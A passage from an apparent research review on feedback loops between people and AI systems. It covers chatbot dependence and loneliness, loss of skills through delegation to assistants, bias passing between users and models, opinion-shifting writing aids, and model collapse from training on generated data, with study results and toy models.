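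These problems are serious, but we can't tell from the study how common they are, because every post came from someone who already felt addicted or feared addiction. There is also no official diagnosis of chatbot addiction. According to *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, some studies are based on criteria developed for gaming or social media.

Some of the newer evidence meets part of the strict definition of attachment. Kirk and colleagues measured sadness when conversations ended, which resembles distress at separation. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that some users grieve when an update changes their companion's personality. Neither finding covers the other three functions of attachment.

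Whether dependence is called addiction matters for diagnosis and treatment, but it matters less for the feedback loop, which could also operate among people who would never count as addicted. People in the deactivation experiment mostly used ChatGPT for work and information, and they still spent more time with others without it.

### How much of the circle is known

There is now experimental evidence that chatbot use affects loneliness, though it comes mainly from one study and the effect is small. The evidence that loneliness affects how people use chatbots comes from surveys.

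In Zhao and colleagues' study, giving up an entire AI habit for two weeks lowered loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations, which allows a rough guess at the loop gain. For the gain to reach 1, a rise in loneliness of 0.10 standard deviations would have to increase AI use by as much as that whole habit, which seems implausible for people who mostly want help with tasks. For these users, any loop probably levels off quickly.

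The estimate could be far too low for lonely people who spend hours a day with a companion app. It could also be too low over longer periods, since the break reduced loneliness more among people with older ChatGPT accounts. Nobody has run a comparable experiment on heavy users of companion apps.

An experiment like Li and colleagues' could test the missing direction, whether loneliness increases chatbot use. Researchers would give some lonely chatbot users a person to text, check that their loneliness fell, and log how much they used the chatbot over the following months. If they used it at least as much as a control group, the loneliness loop would be much less plausible.

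Even then, the experiment would measure only the effects on the user. To find out whether versions that make people lonelier tend to win A/B tests, a company would have to measure loneliness in those tests. Meta's published results for its companion characters do not include such a measure.

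## Reliance on AI and the loss of skills

People who use assistants for work rather than companionship can come to depend on them in a different way, by losing skills. Suppose an analyst lets an assistant write her database queries. She finishes sooner but gets less practice, and after some months she is slower and makes more mistakes when she writes a query herself. Delegating then saves her more time than it used to, so she delegates more.

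Reliance on AI and loss of skill form a self-reinforcing loop only if delegating to AI lowers skill and lower skill leads people to delegate more. Dozens of experiments bear on whether using AI lowers skill or slows learning, but hardly any bear on whether lower skill increases delegation.

### Practice and disuse

An invented model illustrates why the less studied half matters. Let S be a person's skill at some task, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The person does a share S of the work and delegates the other 1 − S. Practice restores missing skill at rate a, and disuse erodes existing skill at rate b:

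gain from practice = a × S × (1 − S)
loss from disuse = b × (1 − S) × S
change per step = (a − b) × S × (1 − S)

With a = 0.1, b = 0.3 and S = 0.8, the change is −0.032, so skill falls to 0.768. The person now delegates 23% of the work instead of 20%, and the next fall in skill is larger. The table compares this person with someone who always delegates 20%, perhaps because an employer fixes the share.

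| Step | Skill if delegation grows as skill falls | Skill if delegation stays at 20% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.62 |
| In the end | 0 | 0.57 |

Both people lose exactly the same amount in the first step, so a short experiment on skill can't show which path someone is on.

For a person close to full skill, each step multiplies the missing skill by about 1 + b − a. This factor is the loop gain, which is 1.2 here. If practice restores skill faster than disuse erodes it, the gain is below 1 and skill recovers. The design of a tool can change both rates. For example, an assistant that explains its answers may slow the loss of skill on delegated tasks.

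The model leaves out deadlines, prices and practice outside work. *Cognitive Debt* (2026) sets out a fuller model in which people choose how much reasoning to outsource and, separately, how much to practise deliberately, so someone can delegate heavily and still keep a skill. Using AI purely as a tutor or checker doesn't count as outsourcing in this fuller model.

A beginner with S = 0 delegates everything and never starts to learn. Deskilling covers both this case and an expert's decline, but the two require different evidence. To show that people fail to acquire a skill, researchers can compare learners with and without AI. To show that experts lose a skill, they have to test experts before and after they start using AI. Overreliance, which means following a system's wrong advice, is a separate problem. It can happen to people whose skills are intact, for instance because they are in a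 hurry, though less skilled people are also less likely to spot the mistake.

### Mathematics lessons with two kinds of tutor

In autumn 2023, nearly a thousand students at a large Turkish high school took part in an experiment on learning mathematics with GPT-4. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) reports the results. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students solved practice problems and then took an exam without any aids. Every exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems, and both the practice and the exam counted towards the students' grades.

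The researchers randomly assigned about 50 classes to practise with only books and notes, with GPT Base, or with GPT Tutor. GPT Base worked much like ChatGPT. GPT Tutor had instructions to give hints but never the full solution, and teachers had supplied it with the correct solutions and common mistakes.

| Practised with | Practice score | Exam score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Books and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
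| GPT Base | 13.7 points higher | 5.4 points lower |
| GPT Tutor | 36.1 points higher | 0.4 points lower (not significant) |

GPT Base improved practice scores by 48% but reduced exam scores by 17% (95% interval roughly 3% to 30%). GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores, yet its users learned no more than students with textbooks. GPT Base users did not realize they had learned less, and GPT Tutor users wrongly thought they had done better on the exam.

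Students most often just asked GPT Base for the answer. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, the researchers did the same ten times for each of 57 problems and found that it was right only 51% of the time. Their estimates imply that GPT Base raised practice scores by about 36 points on problems it always solved and lowered them by about 9 points on problems where its reasoning was always wrong. Arithmetic errors hurt scores about as much as faulty reasoning, although they should have been easier to catch, which suggests that many students simply copied its answers.

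However, GPT-4's faulty reasoning on a practice problem did not significantly affect how students did on the matching exam problem. Students seem to have learned less because they skipped the work, not because wrong solutions misled them. Current models are much better at mathematics than GPT-4 was in 2023, but students who let them do the work would still miss the practice.

Students took the exam right after practicing, so the experiment shows how much they learned in a session, not whether they fell behind permanently. GPT Tutor also differed from GPT Base in the hints and the teachers' solutions, and the comparison can't fully separate the effects of these two differences.

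### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied people who needed to add to skills they already had. They recruited 52 programmers who wrote Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and a random half could consult an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

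Keeping a control group from using AI proved difficult. In the first pilot study, 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, which had stricter warnings, around 25% still did. For the main study, the researchers switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 on the quiz. This is about 15 percentage points, though the paper gives the gap as 17%. The gap was largest on debugging questions. People without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which may have taught them how to debug. According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, and this difference was not statistically significant.

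From the recordings, Shen and Tamkin identified six ways of using the assistant:

| Way of using the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Quiz score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find or check for errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
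| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |

People who used the assistant to understand the library scored about as well as the control group, and those who asked only about concepts were also fairly quick. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so more capable or more curious programmers may have asked better questions and would perhaps have scored well anyway. The groups are also tiny, and the 86% comes from two people. To establish that asking for explanations preserves learning, researchers would have to assign people to do it.

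### Doctors who stop using the software

Evidence that experts lose skills comes mainly from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Software can mark possible growths on the screen as the doctor looks. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without this software at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 19 experienced doctors did the 1,443 examinations. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the software was introduced and 22.4% after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

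Nobody assigned doctors or patients at random, so something other than the software may explain the fall in detection. Detection could have changed with the season or as part of a longer trend. Once the doctors were using the software for some patients, those they examined without it may also have differed from earlier patients. Adjusting for measured differences did not remove the association, but it can't account for unmeasured ones.

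A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had the AI software, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table shows the share of examinations in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

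| Doctors | Before | With the software | After removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 with less experience | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more experience | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's results differed significantly before and after. The margin of error for the experienced doctors still allows a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Their detection rate also hardly changed while they had the software, so perhaps they never relied on it enough to lose skill. For the less experienced doctors, about 17 months passed between the first and last phases, and the experience they gained in that time could have hidden a loss of skill.

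Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing may explain the conflict. The Polish doctors were still using the software with other patients when researchers measured their unaided performance, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Someone who is used to seeing growths marked on a screen may search less actively for a while and then recover. They also cite a study in which people's eyes travelled a shorter distance when the software was on. If this explanation is right, the effect is closer to a temporary habit than to the steady erosion in the toy model. A randomised trial could check this by testing doctors during and after use.

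### Other evidence from education

In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Kosmyna and colleagues measured electrical activity in the brains of 54 people as they wrote essays. According to *PAUSE* (2026), those who used ChatGPT showed the weakest connectivity between brain networks, felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling what they had written. They remained less engaged when they later wrote without it, but *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) notes that only 18 participants took part in that last session.

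Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, argue for a more conservative interpretation of that study's results. One reason for caution is that lower brain activity during a task doesn't show a lost ability, since a person who lets ChatGPT write an essay has less to think about. Participants' trouble recalling their essays is more informative, but it concerns one piece of work, not writing skill in general.

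In a Stanford University review, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), Walker, Fesler and colleagues drew on a collection of 1,686 papers and found only 52 that provided strong evidence of cause and effect. Earlier summaries of the field are not a reliable alternative, since an audit described by Barshay in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (2026) found serious flaws in such work.

Walker and colleagues conclude that AI is more likely to help when students use it to understand material than when they have it produce their work, though neither use has consistent effects. In one study they cover, Contractor and Reyes had 211 American undergraduates learn an unfamiliar technical subject and write an essay about it, using either AI or traditional resources. The AI group knew more about the subject immediately afterwards and a week later. Students who had mainly used AI to draft the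 essay wrote better essays with it, but lost that advantage when they wrote without it. Like the programmers, these students had chosen how to use AI.

Withholding answers does not always help, either. Cao and colleagues studied 199 American college students and found that those who immediately received the correct answer with an explanation did better on a later test than those who first got encouragement and hints. This seems to contradict the Turkish experiment, possibly because GPT Base often gave wrong answers and GPT Tutor had the teachers' own material. The content of the help may matter more than whether it comes as a hint. Oreopoulos and colleagues found that adding an AI tutor to a mathematics platform improved results on the practised material only when students had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on.

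These experiments usually last hours or days, but Rismanchian and colleagues analysed 3.2 million interactions with a mathematics platform over ten years. They compared word problems, which students can easily paste into a chatbot, with problems based on graphs, which were harder to enter. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on the word problems than on the graph problems, and their performance on word problems in supervised tests fell relative to graph problems. The comparison rules out causes that would affect both kinds equally, such as a general decline in effort after the pandemic. However, the researchers inferred AI use from how easy a problem was to paste, so another change specific to word problems could have contributed.

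### Whether lower skill increases reliance

Weaker performers have more to gain from delegating. In the Turkish experiment, both AI tutors narrowed the gaps in students' practice scores but not in their exam scores. Shen and Tamkin cite studies of call centres, consulting and writing in which less skilled workers benefited most from AI. A person whose skill has declined would therefore have a stronger reason to use AI.

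Some evidence also suggests that less skilled people use AI more. Shen and Tamkin describe a semester-long study by Poitras and colleagues in which less proficient students in a programming course were more likely to ask AI for help. The study compared different students, and weaker ones may ask for more help of every kind, so it doesn't show that someone who loses skill goes on to use AI more.

*Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026), a survey of 299 STEM students by Choudhuri and colleagues, raises the possibility of a "cognitive debt cycle", in which delegation weakens ability and weaker ability makes AI more necessary. The survey also found that senior students were not automatically more responsible users than junior ones. This fits the cycle poorly, since more advanced students should generally rely on AI less if lack of skill is the main cause of reliance. However, seniority is only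 a rough guide to skill, and advanced students also face harder work.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment that comes closer to observing both halves of the loop. Participants solved puzzles without AI, then with AI on request, then without it again. Those with cheaper access asked for help more often, which shows that reliance can rise without any change in skill. People who asked for help did worse once it was removed. AI may have hindered their learning, but even among people who start out equally able, those who find the puzzles harder may ask more often.

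Skill may affect how people use AI as well as how much they use it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025. Ordinary users whose practice records showed stronger signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly, but this pattern did not appear among users linked to the teams of two elite contests. The paper attributes the difference to the contests' ban on AI, which it says selects for people who use AI alongside practice rather than in place of it. If so, the loop would be weaker for experts than for everyone else.

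People who lose a skill might not delegate more, because they may not notice the loss. The GPT Base users who learned less were unaware of it, so they had no new reason to ask for more help, but also no reason to practise more. Experts sometimes have a reason to delegate that beginners lack, because they can check the result quickly.

A fairly simple experiment, not yet run, could test the second half of the loop, in which lower skill leads people to delegate more. Researchers would train a random half of a group in some skill, give everyone the same assistant at the same price, and record how much each person delegates over the following months. If the trained half delegated less, that would be evidence of the effect, and the size of the difference would help to estimate the loop's gain. Companies' own records can't replace this experiment. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*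 (2026) points out that usage logs cover enormous numbers of people but don't show what they can do unaided, while experiments measure ability on a much smaller scale.

Users' reactions are also a poor guide for companies that train or select assistants on them. According to Walker and colleagues, students often report better experiences with AI even when they don't learn more. An assistant that finishes people's work could therefore win an A/B test against one that teaches them. It is not known whether this has led any real product to do more of the work, or how much users who had lost skills would contribute to such a shift. People who write less themselves also leave less human-written text for training later models.

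### Skills people can afford to lose

Losing a skill isn't always harmful. Edutopia's *Powerful Studies to Read on Artificial Intelligence* observes that writing did not ruin memory and calculators did not destroy mathematics. If a tool is dependable and always at hand, the time it saves may be worth more than the ability it replaces. Shen and Tamkin expect remembering exact code syntax to become less important than designing a system, and they left code writing out of their quiz.

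Bastani and colleagues reply that ChatGPT differs from a calculator because it covers far more kinds of intellectual work and often makes mistakes. The second point has weakened as models have improved. Suppose an assistant makes a mistake in 10% of tasks and its user catches 80% of them, so 2% of tasks end with an unnoticed mistake. If the user's skill declines and they catch only half, the figure rises to 5%. But if the assistant improves until it makes a mistake in only 2% of tasks, the figure returns to 2% even if the user catches none of them.

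This calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, though they often aren't. An autopilot handles ordinary flying well, but a pilot must be able to take over when it fails. Bastani and colleagues note that the US aviation regulator has advised pilots to limit their use of autopilot for this reason. Programmers similarly need to be able to find errors in code to supervise an AI assistant, and debugging was where the AI group in Shen and Tamkin's experiment fell furthest behind.

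The argument about breadth is stronger. A calculator carries out a step the user has already chosen, but a student who asks an AI for the whole solution also skips choosing the steps, which is much of what later mathematics builds on. A working adult who already has that foundation can hand over more routine work without the same loss of skill.

In colonoscopy, the harm from losing skill depends on how a hospital uses the software. If doctors had it for every examination, and found at least as many growths with it as they once found alone, a decline in their unaided skill would do patients little harm unless the equipment failed. In Poland, doctors were still examining some patients without it, and any decline would harm those patients. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more growths with the software than without it, so using it would not have been worth even a small loss of skill.

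## Biases that pass between people and models

People who let an AI system make a judgement for them may also adopt its biases, which can then pass into later models. People judge something with a slight bias, a model trained on their judgements shows a larger one, people who use the model adopt some of that bias, and what they then decide or write is used to train the next model. Bias amplification means that the bias grows beyond its level in the system's original training data.

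### Judging sad and happy faces

The most complete experiment on this loop covers every step except the last. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time, a bias of 3 percentage points. The researchers then trained a neural network on the 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new sets. It classified 65% of them as more sad.

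The network amplified the bias because the answers were noisy. Participants were right only 63% of the time, so a set of faces often told the network little about which answer to expect. In that situation the best guess is the more common answer, and giving it every time turns a small majority into a large one. Glickman and Sharot checked this by training the same network on other labels with the same 3-point skew:

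| Labels used for training | Labels that were correct | Bias in the labels | Bias of the network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct labels, slightly skewed | 97% | 3 points | 3 points |
| Participants' answers | 63% | 3 points | 15 points |
| Random labels, slightly skewed | 50% | 3 points | 50 points |

Next, 50 new people did the task alone and showed no overall bias after some practice. They then judged 300 more sets. For each set, they gave their own answer, saw the network's answer and decided whether to switch. They switched in 33% of the cases where the network disagreed. Their first answers also shifted, even though they gave these before seeing the network's answer for that set. The share of first answers that were "more sad" rose from 50.7% in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last, and averaged 56.3%.

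In a control experiment, people replaced the network. A second group studied answers from the first and then judged new sets, calling 54.8% of them more sad. A third group saw the second group's answers and did not become significantly more biased (they called 50.6% of sets more sad before and 51.5% during). When their answers differed from the ones they were shown, they changed their own only 11% of the time.

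The human partners' bias was only about a third as large as the network's, which explains part of the difference. People's beliefs about their partner also mattered. When the researchers passed the human answers off as an AI's, the share of "more sad" answers rose from 49.0% to 54.6% over the session. When they passed the network's answers off as a person's, it rose from 50.5% to 55.3%, less than when the network's answers were correctly labeled.

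In one pass through the loop, the bias rose from about 3 points in the first group to about 6 in the people who used the network. That suggests a loop gain of 2, but the figure is very uncertain. The 95% interval for the first group's bias runs from 1 to 6 points, which alone allows a gain from about 1 to 6. The researchers didn't train a second network on the newly biased answers, so nobody knows whether the bias would have kept growing. People working alone tended to lose their bias with practice, which would counteract any growth.

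### How much of a bias people adopt

Glickman and Sharot ran two further experiments with quite different tasks. In one, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right, and worked with three simple algorithms in turn. One was always correct, one was noisy, and one overestimated by about 25 percentage points. In a follow-up, 50 people worked for longer with only the biased algorithm.

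The other experiment used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When asked for photos of a financial manager, it produced white men 85% of the time, although 44% of American financial managers are men of any race. Participants repeatedly chose which of six people, who differed in race and sex, was most likely to be a financial manager. They picked the white man 32.4% of the time before seeing the generated images and 38.2% afterwards. Among people who saw abstract patterns instead, the rate hardly changed (28.4% before, 27.3% after).

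Dividing people's shift by the size of the system's bias gives a rough idea of how much they adopted.

| Task | System's bias | Shift in people's judgements | Share adopted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faces | 15 points | 6.4 points | 42% |
| Dots, three algorithms in turn | 25 points | 2.0 points | 8% |
| Dots, biased algorithm only | 25 points | 5.0 points | 20% |
| Financial managers | 53 points above participants' own first choices | 5.8 points | 11% |

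If people adopt 10% of a model's bias, the model has to multiply their bias by ten for the loop gain to reach 1. The network in the face task multiplied it by five. So the doubling in that task may be unusual, and in many other settings the bias would level off.

The image experiment probably overstates how much of the bias people keep. People who are asked who looks like a financial manager, shown AI-generated pictures of financial managers, and then asked again may guess what the researchers are looking for. The researchers also say they don't know how long the effects last.

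Accuracy spreads the same way bias does. The correct algorithm reduced people's average error on the dots from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Participants thought it had influenced them more than the biased algorithm had, although the two effects were about equally large. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* similarly found that suggestions from GPT-3.5 could strengthen people's gender stereotypes or reverse them, depending on which way the researchers had tilted the suggestions.

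### Writing aids that shift opinions

Most people encounter a model's biases in text. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. A writing assistant that argued for one side changed what people wrote and the opinions they reported in a later survey.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, followed this up in 2026 with two experiments on 2,582 people. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes them. In the first, participants wrote a short essay on standardised testing in schools. Some saw suggested continuations of about 24 words that favoured testing, which they could accept with the tab key. Their opinions ended up nearly half a point more favourable to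 testing, on a five-point scale, than those of people who wrote unaided. Reading the same arguments as a list before writing had a weaker effect.

About 30% of the people with autocomplete accepted no suggestions, and their opinions moved too. Seeing the suggestions may therefore be enough to change opinions, though people who reject every suggestion may differ from the average person in the control group. The second experiment partly avoids this problem because the researchers had recorded each person's opinion weeks earlier. On the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking, people moved from their earlier position towards the AI's, and the control group did not.

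About three-quarters of participants found the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American in *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* that people's attitudes still shifted when the researchers told them about the bias, both before and after they saw the suggestions.

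The cause isn't settled. People may adjust their opinion to fit what they have written, or the AI's arguments may come to mind more easily afterwards. *Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a related explanation, that people who write with AI spend less effort retrieving ideas from memory and more on evaluating and extending the ones on the screen.

In all these experiments, the researchers deliberately made the assistant take sides and measured opinions soon afterwards. Commercial assistants aren't instructed to take sides, so it matters whether they favor one anyway.

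### Small edits in a large network

Language models often shift the opinion expressed in a text when they edit it. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, had nine models rewrite posts and arguments on 13 contested topics, with instructions to keep the writer's meaning. They scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) before and after the rewrite. Google's Gemma 3 12B, for instance, shifted posts in favour of every topic tested except atheism. Asking a model for its opinion is a poor way to predict how it will shift a text. The models spoke favourably of atheism when asked directly but tended to edit posts against it.

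To see what such edits might add up to, Tsirtsis and colleagues used a standard model of how opinions spread. Each person gives weight λ to their original opinion and the rest to what their contacts appear to think. The AI sits in between and changes an opinion x into

m·x + (1 − m)·ν

where ν is the position it pulls towards, and a smaller m means a stronger pull. If everyone is equally stubborn and contacts influence each other equally, then

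long-run shift in average opinion = (1 − λ) / (1 − m(1 − λ)) × average bias of a single edit

The loop gain, m(1 − λ), is the fraction of a shift that people pass on to one another in each round. With m = 0.9 and λ = 0.3, the gain is 0.63 and the long-run shift is 1.9 times the bias of one edit. If people are more easily influenced (λ = 0.1), the gain rises to 0.81 and the long-run shift to 4.7 times that bias. In simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, where 60% let Gemma edit everything they posted, the shift reached 8.9 times the bias of one edit.

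This loop doesn't depend on retraining, since the AI never changes. Only the editing bias was measured, and the rest is a calculation of what could follow from it. The calculation assumes that readers take the edited post for the writer's real opinion and that they get no information from outside the network. Both assumptions make the shift larger.

### When a model's output joins its training data

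Training can complete the feedback loop only if the model's skewed output gets back into the training data. Taori and Hashimoto (2022) analysed the simplest version in *Data Feedback Loops*, where some people label their photos by hand, others accept the model's label, and the developer later retrains on all the photos. How much the bias grows depends on whether the model's outputs are distributed like its training data.

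Suppose 1,000 photos show health workers, and nothing in the pictures reveals their jobs. People have labelled 60% of them "nurse" and 40% "doctor". Each round adds another 1,000 photos, of which people label 200 in the same proportions and the model labels 800. If the model samples its labels, it chooses "nurse" as often as that label appears in the data, but if it always chooses the likelier label, it labels all 800 photos "nurse".

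| Round | Share of "nurse" in the data if the model samples | If it always chooses the likelier answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 60% | 76% |
| 2 | 60% | 81% |
| 3 | 60% | 84% |
| 10 | 60% | 89% |
| In the end | 60% | 92% |

Always saying "nurse" is the more accurate policy. It is right 60% of the time, while sampling is right 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A developer who chooses between them on accuracy will pick the policy that distorts the data.

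Taori and Hashimoto prove a general limit. If training adds at most δ to whatever bias is in the data, and each round adds m examples from people and k from the model, the total amplification never exceeds

δ × (m + k)/m

Here k/(m + k) acts as the loop gain. In the example it is 0.8, so a model that adds 2 points of bias each time it is trained can end up at most 10 points above the human data. If people supply half of the new examples, the limit is 4 points. The proof assumes that δ doesn't increase as the data set grows.

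They then ran the loop on real models, always with simulated users. An image classifier trained on data in which half the pictures showed dogs drifted by only 0.8 points when it supplied 80% of new labels. This stability is probably because classifiers that fit their training data very closely can behave like samplers, even though they always give their top answer.

The results were very different for photos of activities such as cooking. Women made up 70% of the people in the activities studied, but the first model predicted "woman" 90% of the time, rising to 97% after 16 rounds. Most of the amplification therefore came from the initial training, before any feedback. When people labelled half of the new photos, the figure still reached 95%.

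The text experiment compared two versions of GPT-2, one that sampled its words and one that searched for the most likely sentence. It used the number of quotation marks as a sign of repetitive writing. After 13 rounds, the average number per text had risen from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with the search, which was more than the theory's limit.

### Model collapse

Sampling preserves the average but can lose rare items. If 1% of texts mention an unusual fact, a sample of 100 texts has a 37% chance of missing it. A model trained only on a sample that misses the fact can't produce it, and neither can any model trained on that model's output. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) calls this kind of degeneration model collapse. The tails of the original distribution disappear first, and later models drift further from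 the human data.

Developers don't have to discard the human data when they train on model output. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) found that errors kept growing when new data replaced the old in each round, but levelled off when new data was added to the old. Shumailov and colleagues had already found much less damage when they kept a tenth of the original data in each round.

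The 60/40 split shows why. Suppose each model reproduces the proportions in its data exactly, and the latest model generates 100 new texts each round. The split still shifts slightly by chance every round. The table gives the standard deviation, in percentage points, of the share that started at 60%.

| Batches of 100 texts, counting the first, human one | Each batch replaces the last | All batches stay in the data |
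| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 15 | about 6 |
| 100 | 39 | about 6 |
| In the end | 49 (one side has vanished) | at most 6.3 |

When the data accumulate, the t-th batch makes up only 1/t of the total, so the variance it adds shrinks as 1/t². The total variance therefore stays below π²/6, or about 1.64, times the variance of the first batch, however many rounds follow. This is again the Pólya urn, starting with many balls.

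But accumulation stops only random drift. In the photo example, all the human labels stayed in the data, and the share of "nurse" still rose to 92% because the model erred in the same direction every time. Old data also lacks information about new events and new software.

Training on generated text is not always harmful, either. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* describes a simple mathematical model in which generations of learners, each taught by the one before, settle on more structured data. Developers already train assistants on a lot of model-written text, including most of the preference data for OLMo 3, and assistants have kept improving. Developers select and check this text, a step the collapse experiments left out.

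### Preferences that move with the model

Choosing brings the users back in. If people pick the outputs they like and the developer retrains on those, the data follow their preferences, and the outputs may be changing the preferences meanwhile. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, set out a theory of this double movement. It has two equations:

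new model = (1 − η) × reference data + η × outputs that users picked
new preference = (1 − β) × old preference + β × average features of the new model's output

Reference data are real examples that the developer adds in every round, η is the share of training data that comes from users' picks, and β is how fast tastes adapt. When users choose among very many outputs, their picks multiply each output's probability by an exponential of its appeal, as in the formula for RLHF.

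If η is 1, meaning no real data come in, the system can lock in to a single output that users' tastes align with. With enough real data, it settles at the same mix of outputs wherever it starts. Wei and colleagues illustrated both cases with an image generator and simulated users. When the users began with a taste for aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When they began with a taste for cats, cats came to dominate instead. When 90% of the images in each round were real, the ten kinds of picture stayed close to equal shares from both starting points.

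The theorems are much narrower than these results. The lock-in theorem applies only if the winning output already makes up more than three-quarters of what the model produces and users' tastes are already close to it. The stability theorem requires η to be extremely small. With choices as sharp as those in the experiments, users' picks would have to make up less than one ten-billionth of the training data. The experiment was stable at 10%, so real systems may be far more robust than the theorem guarantees.

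The experiments also provide little evidence about changing tastes in particular. The simulated users wanted aeroplanes from the start, and lock-in occurred at different speeds of adaptation. Earlier theory that assumes fixed preferences also predicts that a model retrained on people's choices moves towards what they prefer.

They suggest thinking about which real data to add. They aimed to keep four kinds of picture, such as frogs and trucks, above 8% each. Adding 50% real images in equal proportions failed, but adding 33% weighted towards those four kinds succeeded, at a slightly higher cost.

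### What has happened outside the laboratory

The skew in deployed models is the best supported of these links. For example, in *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT and Gemini for recommendations on topics such as running shoes and hotel chains, and found that both markedly favoured American options.

Such a skew can come from a model's instructions rather than from human data. Tsirtsis and colleagues reproduced a feature of X that uses the Grok model to explain posts, and gave it 39 posts for abortion rights and 39 against. Grok's explanations backed the posts against abortion rights about 24 percentage points more often than the posts for them. The researchers traced this difference to one line in which X instructs the model to challenge "mainstream narratives". Without that line, the difference was no longer significant.

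Model-written text has also entered the human record on a large scale. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White et al., 2026) reports that about 21% of the peer reviews at a recent leading AI conference were AI-generated. These reviews put less weight on a paper's clarity and significance and gave scores a full point higher on average. The paper also reports that models change the meaning of an essay even when told to correct only its grammar. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi et al., 2025) links the spread of language models to less varied writing in general.

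The return of bias into training data is harder to observe. Taori and Hashimoto mention that Google researchers began watermarking the output of their translation system because they worried that it would learn from its own translations on the web. This shows that developers have taken the risk seriously, but it doesn't measure the harm. The evidence that users adopt a model's bias comes from experiments lasting minutes or hours, and the evidence that bias grows over many rounds of retraining comes from simulations. No study has followed one bias from a product to its users and into the product's next version.

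Meanwhile, people have been sharing less fresh data in public. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, studied Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. They compared it with similar sites in Russia and China, where access to ChatGPT was limited, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was then less useful. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow fell by about 25% relative to these other sites.

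This lowers m in Taori and Hashimoto's formula. If people supplied 200 of every 1,000 new examples and now supply 150, while the model still supplies 800, the limit on amplification rises from 5 to 6.3 times δ. Many people now put their questions to a chatbot, whose developer can often keep the conversation, but the answer comes from the model. The public record loses the reply of another programmer who had solved the problem. A chat log replaces that reply only if the user comes back to say what worked.

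## Whether the loops make people more alike or drive groups apart

When programmers ask a chatbot instead of each other, many get their answers from the same few models. If those models also learn from all their users, people's views and writing could grow more alike. But people can also pick a model that suits their politics, and if each model then learns from its own users, political groups could move further apart.

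### How a shared belief could lock in

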